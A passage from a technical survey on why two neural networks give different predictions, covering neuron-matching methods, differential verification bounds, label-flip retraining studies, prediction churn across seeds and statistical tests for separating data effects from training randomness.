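| | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
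| Original, neuron 1 | −0.91 | 1.00 |
| Original, neuron 2 | 0.99 | −0.85 |

Pairing by position gives a total of −1.76 and the exchange gives 1.99, so the algorithm correctly undoes the exchange.

The original's neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.99 with its partner, but for the input (2, 1) it is off and its partner is on. This difference flips the prediction. A high correlation means two neurons respond similarly across many inputs, but they can still be in different states for the input the analyst wants to explain.

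Ainsworth and colleagues use a closely related method, choosing the ordering that minimises the total squared distance between the two networks' activations. This is also an assignment problem. The method takes little computation, since it needs at most one pass of the data through each network and then a separate assignment for each layer.

Rescaling a neuron's activations changes their squared distance from another neuron's activations but not the correlation between them. Suppose one neuron has activations 1 and 2 on two inputs, and a second neuron has 4 and 3. In a copy of the network, the first neuron's activations are ten times larger (10 and 20) and its outgoing weights are ten times smaller. The total squared distance is 405 for the true pairing and 335 for the wrong one, so minimizing squared distance selects the wrong pairing. The correlations are 1 for both true pairs and −1 for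 both wrong pairs. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the two criteria worked equally well on their trained networks, so such extreme rescaling may be rare in practice.

### Neurons without a good partner

Li and colleagues also tried a looser method that paired each neuron with the one it correlated with most in the other network, even if that neuron was already paired. For most neurons, the two methods chose the same partner. The best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had only about 0.3, even when neurons could share partners. The average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. The weak matches were not due to the choice of correlation as the measure, since seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same when the researchers used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

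Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network used six neurons to represent human faces and the other used five. Five pairs would match well, but the sixth neuron would be paired with whichever neuron was left, which may have nothing to do with faces. If the sixth neuron is on and its partner is off, a comparison of patterns will count this as a switched neuron, although the two never had the same role. An analyst should therefore check each pair's correlation before interpreting a difference in its states.

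Different widths cause a similar problem. The last hidden layer of ResNet-152 is twice as wide as that of DenseNet-121, so a one-to-one pairing leaves at least half of ResNet-152's neurons without a partner. Letting neurons share partners avoids this but counts some of DenseNet-121's neurons more than once. Similarity scores for whole layers, which a later section covers, don't need a pairing.

### Matching groups of neurons

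Two networks may also represent the same information with different combinations of neurons. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for matching groups of neurons between networks. It describes each neuron by its activation vector, the list of its activations over a set of inputs. Two groups, one from each network, match if the vector of every neuron in either group can be approximated by a weighted sum of the vectors in the other group, within a relative error ε.

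For example, suppose that on three inputs one network has neurons p = (1, 0, 2) and q = (0, 1, 1), and the other has r = (1, 1, 3) and s = (1, 2, 4). No neuron is a multiple of another, but the two groups match exactly, because p = 2r − s and q = s − r, while r = p + q and s = p + 2q. The next layer uses only weighted sums of these activations, so it can compute the same things from r and s as from p and q. However, the on/off states do not match, since on the first input p is on and q is off, while r and s are both on.

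To find all the neurons that have a match, the algorithm starts with both complete layers. It removes any neuron that it cannot reconstruct from the other network's remaining neurons, and repeats this until it can remove no more. The remaining neurons form the "maximum match", which contains every other match. To find a small group around a particular neuron, a second algorithm keeps removing neurons from the maximum match as long as the chosen one still belongs to a match. Both algorithms run in polynomial time. Listing all the small groups around a neuron can take far longer if there are many of them. The method also needs many inputs, because with fewer inputs than neurons almost any group can reconstruct any other.

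Wang and colleagues applied this to networks of identical design trained from different starting weights, and found very low similarity in almost all convolutional layers. This is less encouraging than Li and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible. A correlation of 0.9 is high for a pair of neurons, but it leaves 19 percent of one neuron's variance unexplained by the other, so the pair would not count as a match under a strict ε. If an analyst studying a flipped prediction can't pair single neurons across independently trained networks, the low similarity suggests that pairing groups won't help either.

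### Matching weights

*Git Re-Basin* also includes a method that needs no data. If two neurons have similar incoming and outgoing weights, they probably do the same job. The method therefore looks for the orderings of network B's hidden layers that bring its weights as close as possible to network A's, by maximising

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_(L−1)ᵀ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.

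Each ordering appears in two neighbouring terms, so the layers can't be solved separately. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Ainsworth and colleagues settle for an approximation:

1. Start with network B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. Finding the best order for this one layer is then an ordinary assignment problem.
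3. Do the same for the other hidden layers, and keep going round until nothing changes.

Every change increases the total and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure must stop, though not necessarily at the best ordering. On one graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50 and 194 seconds for a very wide ResNet-20. In a few tests on networks whose neurons the researchers had shuffled, it recovered the exact shuffle within three or four rounds.

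Making repeated passes through the layers during matching was important. A network made by matching two ResNet-50 classifiers and averaging their weights reached 51 percent accuracy on ImageNet with repeated passes, but about 7 percent with a single pass.

They tested a matching mainly by measuring the barrier, which is how much the loss rises when the two networks' weights are blended. Matching removed the barrier for simple networks that classify handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it did so only for networks much wider than usual, and on ImageNet it reduced the barrier by 67 percent. They list several cases where their methods fail, including narrow networks and networks early in training. A third method, which learns the ordering by training, gave slightly better results but required much more computation.

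The barrier is only indirect evidence for explaining a prediction flip. A low barrier suggests that the pairing is good overall, but any particular pair of neurons may still be mismatched. A high barrier is ambiguous, as in Kwok and colleagues' experiment, because the algorithm may have missed a better ordering.

### Identical outputs from neurons that don't match

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks by hand that no reordering can reconcile. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the correct class is positive when x1 is negative and x2 is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons, with these activations:

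| Layer | Network G | Network H |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | 1 − x1 and ReLU(−x2) | ReLU(x1) and 1 + x2 |
| Hidden layer 2 | ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x2) | ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x2) |
| Output | −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x2) | −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x2) |

Both networks classify an input as "positive", meaning the output is non-negative, exactly when neither ReLU is on. But G tests x2 in its first hidden layer and x1 in its second, and H does the reverse. None of the four possible orderings lets the networks be blended without a barrier. With the neurons in the order shown, the hidden-layer weights have opposite signs and cancel in the halfway blend, which outputs −1 for every input.

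Matching by activations does no better in the first hidden layer. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, pairing neurons by position gives correlations of −0.89, and swapping H's two neurons raises them only to zero. For the input (0.5, 0.5), G's pattern in that layer is (1, 0) and H's is (1, 1), so no reordering can make them match. Yet the next layer matches perfectly, and the two networks give the same outputs everywhere in the square.

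An analyst who looked only at the first hidden layer would conclude that the networks work quite differently. This is true in the sense that they perform the same two tests in a different order. The knowledge matrix would not show this difference, because the two networks compute the same function. Neither comparison is wrong, but a difference in neurons that doesn't affect any output cannot explain a changed prediction.

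Ainsworth and colleagues designed this pair as a difficult case, and they argue that ordinary training tends to avoid such solutions. The pair shows that two networks can have unmatched neurons and still produce identical outputs, but not how often this happens.

### Fine-tuned language models

In a fine-tuned pair, an analyst can usually skip the matching and compare neurons by position. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, did this for medical language models. They studied eight models from three families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5), including a medical version in each family and the model that it was fine-tuned from. They ran 100 million tokens of biomedical articles through each model and counted a neuron as on if its gate had a positive value. For each layer they computed

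Δ = EditDist(z_pt, z_ft) / d

where z_pt and z_ft are the activation patterns before and after fine-tuning and d is the number of neurons in the layer. EditDist is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other.

The distances were small in every layer of every model family. In the Llama models they stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply in the final layers, in the Qwen models they went up and down, and in the Phi models they spiked early. Tanwar and colleagues plot these distances but don't list the values. They do report the cosine similarity between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which was between 0.997 and 1.000. They didn't check whether neurons had changed places, but with weights this similar, large-scale reordering is very unlikely.

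Levenshtein distance is an odd choice for this purpose because it allows insertions and deletions, which shift all the later neurons by one position. The patterns 010101 and 101010 differ at all six positions, so their Hamming similarity is 0. Their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns the first pattern into the second. The Levenshtein distance is never larger than the number of neurons that changed state and can be much smaller.

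The distance between two patterns also depends on how many neurons are on. If a tenth of the neurons are on in each of two unrelated patterns, the patterns will differ at only about 18 percent of positions by chance. A small distance is therefore more informative when compared with the distance expected between unrelated patterns.

The models' answers changed considerably. On BioRed, a test of extracting relationships from biomedical abstracts, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 91.0 percent for the Llama model and from 79.2 to 92.4 percent for the Qwen model. A rise of 13.2 points is possible only if at least 13.2 percent of the answers changed. The average over ten medical tests changed less:

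| Family | Average before | Average after | BioRed before | BioRed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 80.4 | 91.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 92.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

Averages can hide changes in both directions. The Phi model gained only half a point overall, but its accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 82.8 to 72.4 percent.

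So small pattern distances and many changed answers occur in the same pair of models. The study doesn't show whether they occur on the same inputs, because it measured the distances on articles and the accuracy on test questions. The patterns might have changed more on the questions whose answers changed, a few influential neurons might have switched, or the changes might have been mostly margin shifts. Comparing the distances for changed and unchanged answers would help separate these possibilities.

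A small distance is weak evidence that nothing important changed, as another of the study's experiments shows. Setting the most active 1 percent of neurons to zero lowered performance by 20 percent on average. Fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb exactly those neurons so severely, but the result shows that the share of neurons affected is a poor guide to the effect on the answers.

### Bounding the difference over a whole region

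All the comparisons so far use particular inputs. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, use paired neurons to prove something about every input in a region X, namely that

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X

The two networks must have the same architecture, and the method pairs their neurons by position.

Pairing helps because both networks receive the same input. Suppose f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each function separately gives −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, which shows only that the difference is between −4.1 and 4.1. Subtracting f from f′ first gives −0.1x, which is between −0.1 and 0.1.

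ReluDiff applies this idea layer by layer. If a neuron's activation changes from h to h′ and an outgoing weight changes from w to w′, the change in what it passes on is

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The first term is the difference carried over from earlier layers, and the second is the effect of the changed weight. This is the same kind of split as the one between weight changes and switching, but here each term is a range of values covering the whole region.

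In the paper's running example, f′ is a copy of f with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The inputs are x1 between 4 and 6 and x2 between 1 and 5. The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are:

| Neuron | f | f′ | Change in pre-activation | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9x1 − 2.1x2 | 2x1 − 2x2 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

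Neuron 2 is on throughout the region in both networks, so ReLU doesn't alter its change. Neuron 1 is on for some inputs and off for others. Its pre-activation always rises, by at most 1.1, so its activation changes by between 0 and 1.1. The method distinguishes nine cases, because each neuron of a pair can be always on, always off or sometimes on. Continuing through the second hidden layer gives bounds of −0.53 and 6.81 on the change in output. Bounding the two networks separately gives −25.76 and 22.93.

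If the bounds are too wide to prove the claim, ReluDiff divides the region and tries again on each part. To choose the split, it multiplies each input's range by the difference between the networks' slopes for that input, then splits the input with the largest product. It also checks sample inputs for one that disproves the claim. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 842 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and the recognition of human activities from phone sensors. It proved 745 of them, while neither of two tools designed for single networks proved more than 413.

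*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightens the bounds for neurons that are on for only part of the region. In its running example, both inputs are between −2 and 2, and a neuron's pre-activation changes from 1.9x1 − 1.9x2 to 2x1 − 2x2. The difference is 0.1x1 − 0.1x2, which is between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff keeps only those two numbers after the ReLU. NeuroDiff uses the sloping bounds 0.05x1 − 0.05x2 − 0.2 and 0.05x1 − 0.05x2 + 0.2, which retain some information about how the change depends on the input. It also assigns new variables to the differences of some neurons, so that errors can cancel when the same difference reaches the output by several routes.

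| Method | Bounds on the change in output |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The improvement matters most for large regions. In one test, 24 randomly chosen pixels of a digit image could take any value. NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 problems within the time limit, and an improved version of ReluDiff proved one.

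In both sets of experiments, f′ was a copy of f with its weights reduced from 32 to 16 bits, a much smaller change than retraining would normally cause. Paulsen and Wang note that f′ could also be a network trained on slightly different data, but they didn't test this. The arithmetic holds for any pairing of neurons, so the bounds would still be valid, but a poor match would make them wider, perhaps too wide to be useful. For two independently trained networks, it would make sense to match the neurons first.

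A bound on the change in output can rule out prediction flips. If a network has one output and its score is further from zero than the bound everywhere in the region, no prediction there can flip. With several classes, every logit needs a bound, and the gap between the top two logits must be more than twice the largest bound. The ReluDiff experiments bounded only one chosen class's score, which isn't enough to rule out a flip.

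The same calculation can also show whether a neuron switches at only one input or across a region. For x1 between 1.9 and 2.1 and x2 between 0.9 and 1.1, neuron 2 has a pre-activation between −1.2 and −0.8 in the original two-neuron network, so it is always off. In network B, its pre-activation is between 0.06 and 0.34, so it is always on. Neuron 1 is unchanged, so the whole difference in output comes from neuron 2, which lowers B's output by between 0.24 and 1.36 across the region. The prediction doesn't flip everywhere in the region, though. At (2.1, 0.9), B's output is still 0.41.

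## Retraining on altered data, and the variation that occurs without it

Kim and colleagues change a few training labels to test whether the prediction for a person depends on labels that may be biased. They can't try every combination, because changing 10 labels out of 10,000 gives about 2.7 × 10³³ possible datasets, and each would require training a new network. They therefore rank the labels by how strongly each is likely to affect the prediction, and change the highest-ranked ones first.

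### Ranking the labels

The method starts from a person x, a network f trained on the dataset D, and a limit m on the number of labels that may change. Two filters narrow the search. One selects the people to test, such as those whose prediction stays the same when only their recorded sex changes. The other selects the training examples whose labels may change, such as those that belong to x's demographic group and have the same outcome.

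The first ranking replaces the network with linear regression, which has an exact formula for the effect of each label. With labels of +1 and −1, the regression's prediction for x is

ŷ = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + z_n y_n, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

and X contains the training inputs, one row per person. Reversing label i moves the prediction by 2|z_i|, so the method ranks the labels by |z_i|.

Suppose the lender's regression uses a single number, income minus debt. Four past applicants have values of 2, 2, 1 and −1, and labels of +1 (accept), −1, +1 and −1. For a new applicant with a value of 1, z is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1) and the prediction is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, an acceptance. The first two labels share the largest value in z, but reversing them has opposite effects. Reversing the first lowers the prediction to −0.2, a refusal, while reversing the second raises it to 0.6. A filter that keeps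 only past applicants with the same outcome as the new one removes the second label.

The second ranking compares the network's on/off pattern for x with its pattern for each training example, using a Hamming similarity that gives more weight to layers near the output. A match in the last hidden layer counts as 1, and the weight halves with each earlier layer. With two hidden layers, an example that matches x on 24 neurons in the last layer and 16 in the first scores 24 + 8 = 32. Swapping those counts gives 16 + 12 = 28. The reasoning is that the network applies similar linear functions to inputs with similar patterns, so the labels of training examples with patterns like x's should matter more for x.

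After averaging the two normalised scores, the method runs a loop:

1. Reverse the top-ranked label and train a new network f′ with the same random seed.
2. Stop if f′ gives x a different prediction from f.
3. Otherwise reverse the top two labels, then the top three, and so on until the budget runs out.

The experiments used a slightly modified version of this loop. For three small datasets, the budget was one label, so each attempt moved to the next label on the list, and the search ended after trying a tenth of the eligible labels. For four larger datasets, the budget was 0.1 percent of the training labels (between 4 and 28), and the search made ten attempts at each number of labels.

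### Results on seven datasets

Kim and colleagues compared their ranking with a random choice of labels and with a ranking of training examples by their distance from x. All three methods had the same limit on attempts. The table shows how many people's predictions each method reversed. For the small datasets, it also gives the number that an exhaustive search of single-label changes could reverse.

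| Dataset | People tested | Exhaustive search | Kim and colleagues | Random choice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German credit | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| Compas | 200 | not feasible | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Default | 200 | not feasible | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank | 200 | not feasible | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult | 200 | not feasible | 44 | 15 | 15 |

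The success rates on the four larger datasets were 9 to 22 percent, which are lower bounds because the search may have missed some reversals. Kim and colleagues also tried influence functions, an established way of estimating how much each training example affects a prediction. On the Student dataset, these took about one to 70 hours per person before any retraining, so a full comparison was impractical. Their own method took about four seconds per person, including retraining.

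Most of the success comes from the regression. On the Student dataset, the combined ranking reversed 20 predictions, regression alone reversed 18, and activation similarity alone reversed 15. On German credit, they reversed 38, 38 and 34. Adding activation similarity did speed up the search on German credit, where the second attempt succeeded for 12 more people with the combined ranking and 7 more with regression alone. These small differences come from single runs on small datasets, so they are weak evidence that activation patterns help.

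Random choice found a label that reversed the prediction in 17 of the 38 German credit cases, although it tried at most a tenth of the eligible labels for each person. If each person had only one such label, it would have succeeded in about four cases. Many of the 38 people must therefore have had several, perhaps because their scores were near the cutoff or because the network was sensitive to almost any disturbance. The choice of label still mattered, because the combined ranking succeeded on its first attempt for 20 of the 38 people and random choice for only 4.

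### The comparison that is missing

The study's activation ranking compares x with a training example inside the original network f. After retraining, the method checks only which class f′ predicts. The study does not compare the activations of f and f′, so its results don't show whether any of the flips were structural.

Kim and colleagues report that their method reversed some predictions whose original logits were far from zero, and did so more reliably than the two simpler methods. This makes it less likely that all the reversals were borderline cases. Even so, they may not have involved any hidden neuron switching, because a large change in the classifier head can move a logit a long way on its own.

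The missing measurement would be easy to make, because the networks have at most 64 hidden neurons. An analyst would run x through f and f′ and list the neurons that changed state. In both networks, the analyst would also multiply each activation in the last hidden layer by its outgoing weight to get that neuron's contribution to the logit. The analyst would then give the switched neurons their old contributions and recompute the logit of f′. If the old prediction returns, the flip depended on those neurons, as in the lender's network B; otherwise, the switching was incidental, as in network C.

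The analyst would also have to confirm that the two networks' neurons still correspond, and compare the linear functions the networks apply to x, in case a neuron stayed on but now responds to a different input. The result would still need a baseline, because networks trained on the original labels also differ from each other.

### Linear models, where the labels are the only cause

The regression ranking comes from an earlier paper by Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023). They start from the set of all datasets that someone might plausibly have collected if the errors or biases in the data had been different. A prediction is robust if training on any dataset in this set would produce it.

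For linear regression with wrong labels, the method can check this exactly. If up to k labels may be wrong, it calculates how far each permitted change would raise the prediction and applies the k changes that would raise it most. It then does the same for lowering the prediction. Checking 1,000 people took 37 seconds. The table shows the percentage of robust predictions on two datasets about people and one of handwritten digits.

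| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgage approval | Income above $50,000 | Digits 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| 1% | 61.3 | 50.7 | 84.4 |
| 2% | 33.7 | 23.3 | 60.8 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 13.1 |

These models have no random starting weights, so any flipped prediction is due to the labels. They also have no hidden neurons that could switch. Yet changing a well-chosen 1 percent of labels could reverse almost half of the income predictions, so a flip after a small label change is not in itself a sign of structural change.

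The figures describe the worst case, so a prediction that isn't robust may still stay the same under nearly every set of errors that would occur in practice. The result also depends heavily on which errors seem plausible. Meyer and colleagues found that no income prediction was robust when any 12 percent of the labels could be wrong, but over 95 percent were robust when the only possible errors were negative labels given to Black people, who made up less than 2 percent of the dataset.

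### Removing one person

Black and Fredrikson removed a single training example instead of changing labels. They define a person's leave-one-out unfairness as

max over i and k of |Pr[f_S(x) = k] − Pr[f_(S without i)(x) = k]|

where S is the training set, i is the removed example, k is a class, and the probabilities refer to the random choices made during training. Once those choices are fixed, the measure is 1 if some removal changes the prediction and 0 if none does.

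For each dataset, the researchers trained a baseline network and 100 others, each without one randomly chosen example. They used the same seed and starting weights throughout and turned off non-deterministic GPU operations. About 7 percent of people in the German credit data, and 10 percent in Adult, a census dataset, had their prediction changed by at least one of the removals. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other person. For a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, about 77 percent of predictions changed in at least one of 50 removals, rather than 100. This result is harder to interpret because the program paired the photographs during training, which left some variation between runs.

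Some of the affected predictions had been confident. One network gave a 51-year-old self-employed woman an 87 percent probability of earning over $50,000, but predicted that she earned less when it was retrained without one 39-year-old service worker in the data. Her logit must have fallen from about 1.9 to below zero. In linear models, removing an example reversed only predictions within 10 percentage points of 50 percent, except on a dataset of clothing images. Removing one example can evidently change a neural network's output substantially even for inputs far from the decision boundary, although these experiments don't show what changed inside the networks.

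Black and Fredrikson also trained networks with 100 different seeds on unchanged data. Changing the seed affected more people than removing examples did in the German credit and clothing datasets, and fewer in Adult and a dataset of brain recordings. The variation between seeds is therefore about as large as the effect an analyst might attribute to one person's data.

### Churn on unchanged data

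The shares above increase with the number of networks, because they count a person as affected if any one network disagrees with the baseline. Churn avoids this problem by comparing networks in pairs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn in 2021 on five image datasets, with ten training runs on each. The runs on each dataset used the same training images but different starting weights, data orders and random image alterations.

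| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Churn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 5.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 26.8 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 61.0 | 27.0 |

On CIFAR-10, churn was 2.6 percent for correctly classified images and 53.8 percent for misclassified ones. Average churn can therefore be a poor baseline for a particular person.

Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks*, found even higher churn in graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, partly from their neighbours. They varied only the starting weights and measured churn of 10.5 to 46.3 percent on six datasets.

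They also tested whether the networks relied on different neighbours. They measured a neighbour's influence as the output's sensitivity to that neighbour's features, divided by the total sensitivity over all neighbours. If a neighbour has influence a in one network and b in the other, the difference is |a − b| divided by the average of a and b, so it can be at most 200 percent. The average difference was between 49 and 105 percent, but the difference had almost no correlation with whether the prediction stayed the same (−0.03 to 0.05 on the five datasets where they measured this).

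If this holds more widely, finding that two networks use different evidence for an applicant does not explain why they disagree about her, because their evidence may differ just as much for applicants on whom they agree. Roth and Liebig suggest that stable items have redundant evidence, so a network can use different neighbours and still reach the same answer. Predictions were indeed more stable for items whose neighbours mostly had the same label, though the correlation was weak. Their measure also exaggerates changes in the influence of unimportant neighbours. A change from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 100 percent, while one from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as 40 percent. A measure that gave more weight to influential neighbours might show a stronger link with flips.

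Prastalo and Jablonka measured newer flip rates in chemistry by training each network on a bootstrap, a sample drawn with replacement that is as large as the original dataset. Two bootstraps share only about 40 percent of the original examples. Averaging several networks trained on the same bootstrap from different starting weights did not consistently reduce churn between bootstraps, but averaging networks trained on different bootstraps cut it by 40 to 54 percent. This suggests that the data caused more of the churn than the starting weights did, but redrawing a dataset changes far more than a few labels.

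### What fixing the seed controls

A seed determines a program's random numbers, including those that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the effects of these two separately with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. On CPUs, churn was 8.0 percent with neither fixed, 7.9 percent with only the order and the image alterations fixed, and 5.7 percent with only the starting weights fixed. With everything fixed, churn was zero on CPUs but 3.7 percent on GPUs.

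Suppose an analyst removes all this randomness, changes one label and gets a different prediction for the applicant. The label change caused the flip, because nothing else was different, but it might have no effect with another seed. A change unrelated to the applicant, such as Summers and Dinneen's tiny adjustment to one starting weight, might also have reversed her prediction.

For this reason, Kim and colleagues' result with a fixed seed shows that a label can reverse a prediction in one particular training run. They report no repeats with other seeds, which would show how often the label has this effect. Repeats matter more because their search was large. If each retrained network had an independent 1 percent chance of reversing a prediction for reasons unrelated to the label, 100 attempts would produce at least one reversal 63 percent of the time.

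Some parts of training can also change even when the seed is fixed. Kim and colleagues stopped training when performance on separate validation data had not improved for ten rounds, so a changed label could change how long training lasted. Removing an example can change the order of the remaining ones, because a program using the same seed will usually shuffle 999 examples into a different order than they would have in a shuffled list of 1,000. Unless the experimenter fixes the order separately, the effect of the missing example is mixed with the effect of the new order. Changing a label avoids this problem because the number of examples stays the same.

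### Ten runs on each dataset

To separate the effect of the data from that of the seed, an analyst can train several networks on the original dataset D and several on the altered dataset D′, each with a different seed. Suppose 2 of 10 networks trained on D accept the applicant, and 9 of 10 trained on D′ do. Fisher's exact test holds the total at 11 acceptances and calculates how often randomly dividing the 20 networks into two groups of ten would give a split at least this uneven. The two-sided p-value is about 0.005, which is good evidence that the altered data changed her chances.

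If 4 of the networks trained on D accept her and 6 of those trained on D′ do, the p-value is about 0.66. A single network from each group could easily give opposite answers, but the experiment provides almost no evidence that the data made a difference. It doesn't rule out an effect either, because ten runs per dataset can detect only large effects. Even 3 against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.07. With 100 runs on each dataset, 40 against 60 would give a p-value below 0.01.

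The same results can be expressed as disagreements between pairs of networks. Ten networks trained on the same dataset form 45 pairs, and two groups of ten trained on different datasets form 100 pairs with one network from each group.

| Acceptances, D and D′ | Disagreement within D | Within D′ | Between D and D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 of 10 | 36% | 20% | 74% |
| 4 and 6 of 10 | 53% | 53% | 52% |

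In the second case, changing the dataset produces no more disagreement than changing the seed. Reporting only that the two datasets led to different predictions in 52 percent of pairs would make the altered labels look important.

The test must exclude the networks that led the analyst to choose D′. A search like Kim and colleagues' selects D′ because one network trained on it gave the desired answer, so including that network would bias the test towards finding an effect. Testing many people causes a similar problem, because among 182 people with no real effect, up to about nine could have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

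The analyst could instead use the same ten seeds for both datasets, but this would violate Fisher's test's assumption that the two groups are independent. A paired test would be appropriate, which counts how many seeds change from "refuse" to "accept" and how many change the other way. Comparing pairs of networks that share a seed with pairs that don't could hide a real effect of the data, because networks with the same starting weights tend to agree more often.

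### The same comparison for activations

The design also works for activations. For each pair of networks, the analyst calculates a distance between their activations for the applicant, such as the share of neurons in different states. The effect of the data is then

T = average distance between datasets − average distance within datasets

If T is close to zero, the altered labels changed her activations no more than another seed would have.

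The 190 pairs aren't independent because they come from only 20 networks, so a test that assumes independence would give p-values that are too small. A permutation test avoids this by reassigning whole networks to the two groups. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten networks from 20, and the p-value is the share of these that give a T at least as large as the observed T.

Because the seeds differ, the analyst has to pair the neurons first. Poor pairing increases the distances within and between datasets, and this noise can hide a real difference. A small T is therefore stronger evidence that the altered data had little effect if the same procedure can detect a larger, deliberate change to the data.

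In the first example, two networks trained on the original labels go against the majority and accept the applicant. If their activations for her resemble those of the nine accepting networks trained on D′, the altered labels may only have made an already possible solution more common. Otherwise, training on D′ may have produced a new solution. Two networks are too few to tell, so an analyst would need to train more on D.

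### Fine-tuning on random labels

How far activations move also depends on where training starts. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 other images from the same collection, with labels of varying randomness. They numbered the ten classes from 0 to 9 and replaced each label y with

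(y + Y) mod 10

where Y is a random whole number from 0 to d, with every value equally likely. With d = 0 the labels stay correct, with d = 1 about half of them change, and with d = 9 they are completely random. The researchers repeated each experiment with five seeds and used CKA to compare the representations before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on correct labels hardly changed the early layers. The more random the labels were, the more the representations changed. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the representations were closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pre-trained one. Goerttler and Obermayer interpret this as the network unlearning structure that doesn't help it memorise random labels.

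Networks trained from scratch showed the opposite pattern. More random labels led to less change from the starting weights, especially in the early layers, and the networks seemed to memorise the labels mainly in the last layer. Altering the labels in the same way can therefore increase or reduce how much the activations move, depending on whether the network has already learned something useful.

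The smallest alteration in this study changed about half of the labels, roughly 500 times the share that Kim and colleagues allowed. The study also compared each network with its own earlier state, and it used CKA, which measures similarity across a whole set of images. To explain why a prediction flipped after fine-tuning, an analyst would need to fine-tune several copies of the pre-trained network on each version of the labels and compare their activations for the applicant herself.

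## Similarity scores for layers and for single inputs

When two networks divide the same information differently among their neurons, no pairing of neurons works well. Similarity scores avoid this problem by comparing the representation matrices of whole layers, without matching individual neurons.

Let R be the representation matrix of one network, with n rows (inputs) and d columns (neurons), and let R′ be the other network's matrix. The rows must list the same inputs in the same order, but the columns don't have to correspond. For most scores, the first step is to centre each column by subtracting that neuron's average activation. The formulas below assume centred matrices.

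### A layer and its rotated copy

Suppose a layer of two neurons has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. For four inputs, a second network has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees:

| Input | First network | Second network | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 0) |
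| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |

The networks look quite different when compared neuron by neuron. Each neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with its counterpart, and swapping the second network's neurons doesn't improve the match, because one of the correlations becomes −0.71. The patterns differ for two of the four inputs.

But the rotation doesn't change the distances between the activations for different inputs, and a readout (a later layer that takes weighted sums of the activations) can undo it. If the second network's activations are b1 and b2, the first network's are (b1 + b2)/√2 and (b2 − b1)/√2. A readout with suitably adjusted weights therefore gives the same outputs, as in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

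This argument holds only if the second network's readout has those adjusted weights. If both networks computed their logit as half the first activation plus the second, input 3 would have a logit of 0.5 in the first network and −0.71 in the second, and the prediction would flip. The argument also fails if a ReLU comes between the rotation and the readout. The ReLU would turn inputs 3 and 4 into (0, 0) in the second network, so later layers would give both the same output, while in the first network the two inputs would remain different.

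### How much a score should ignore

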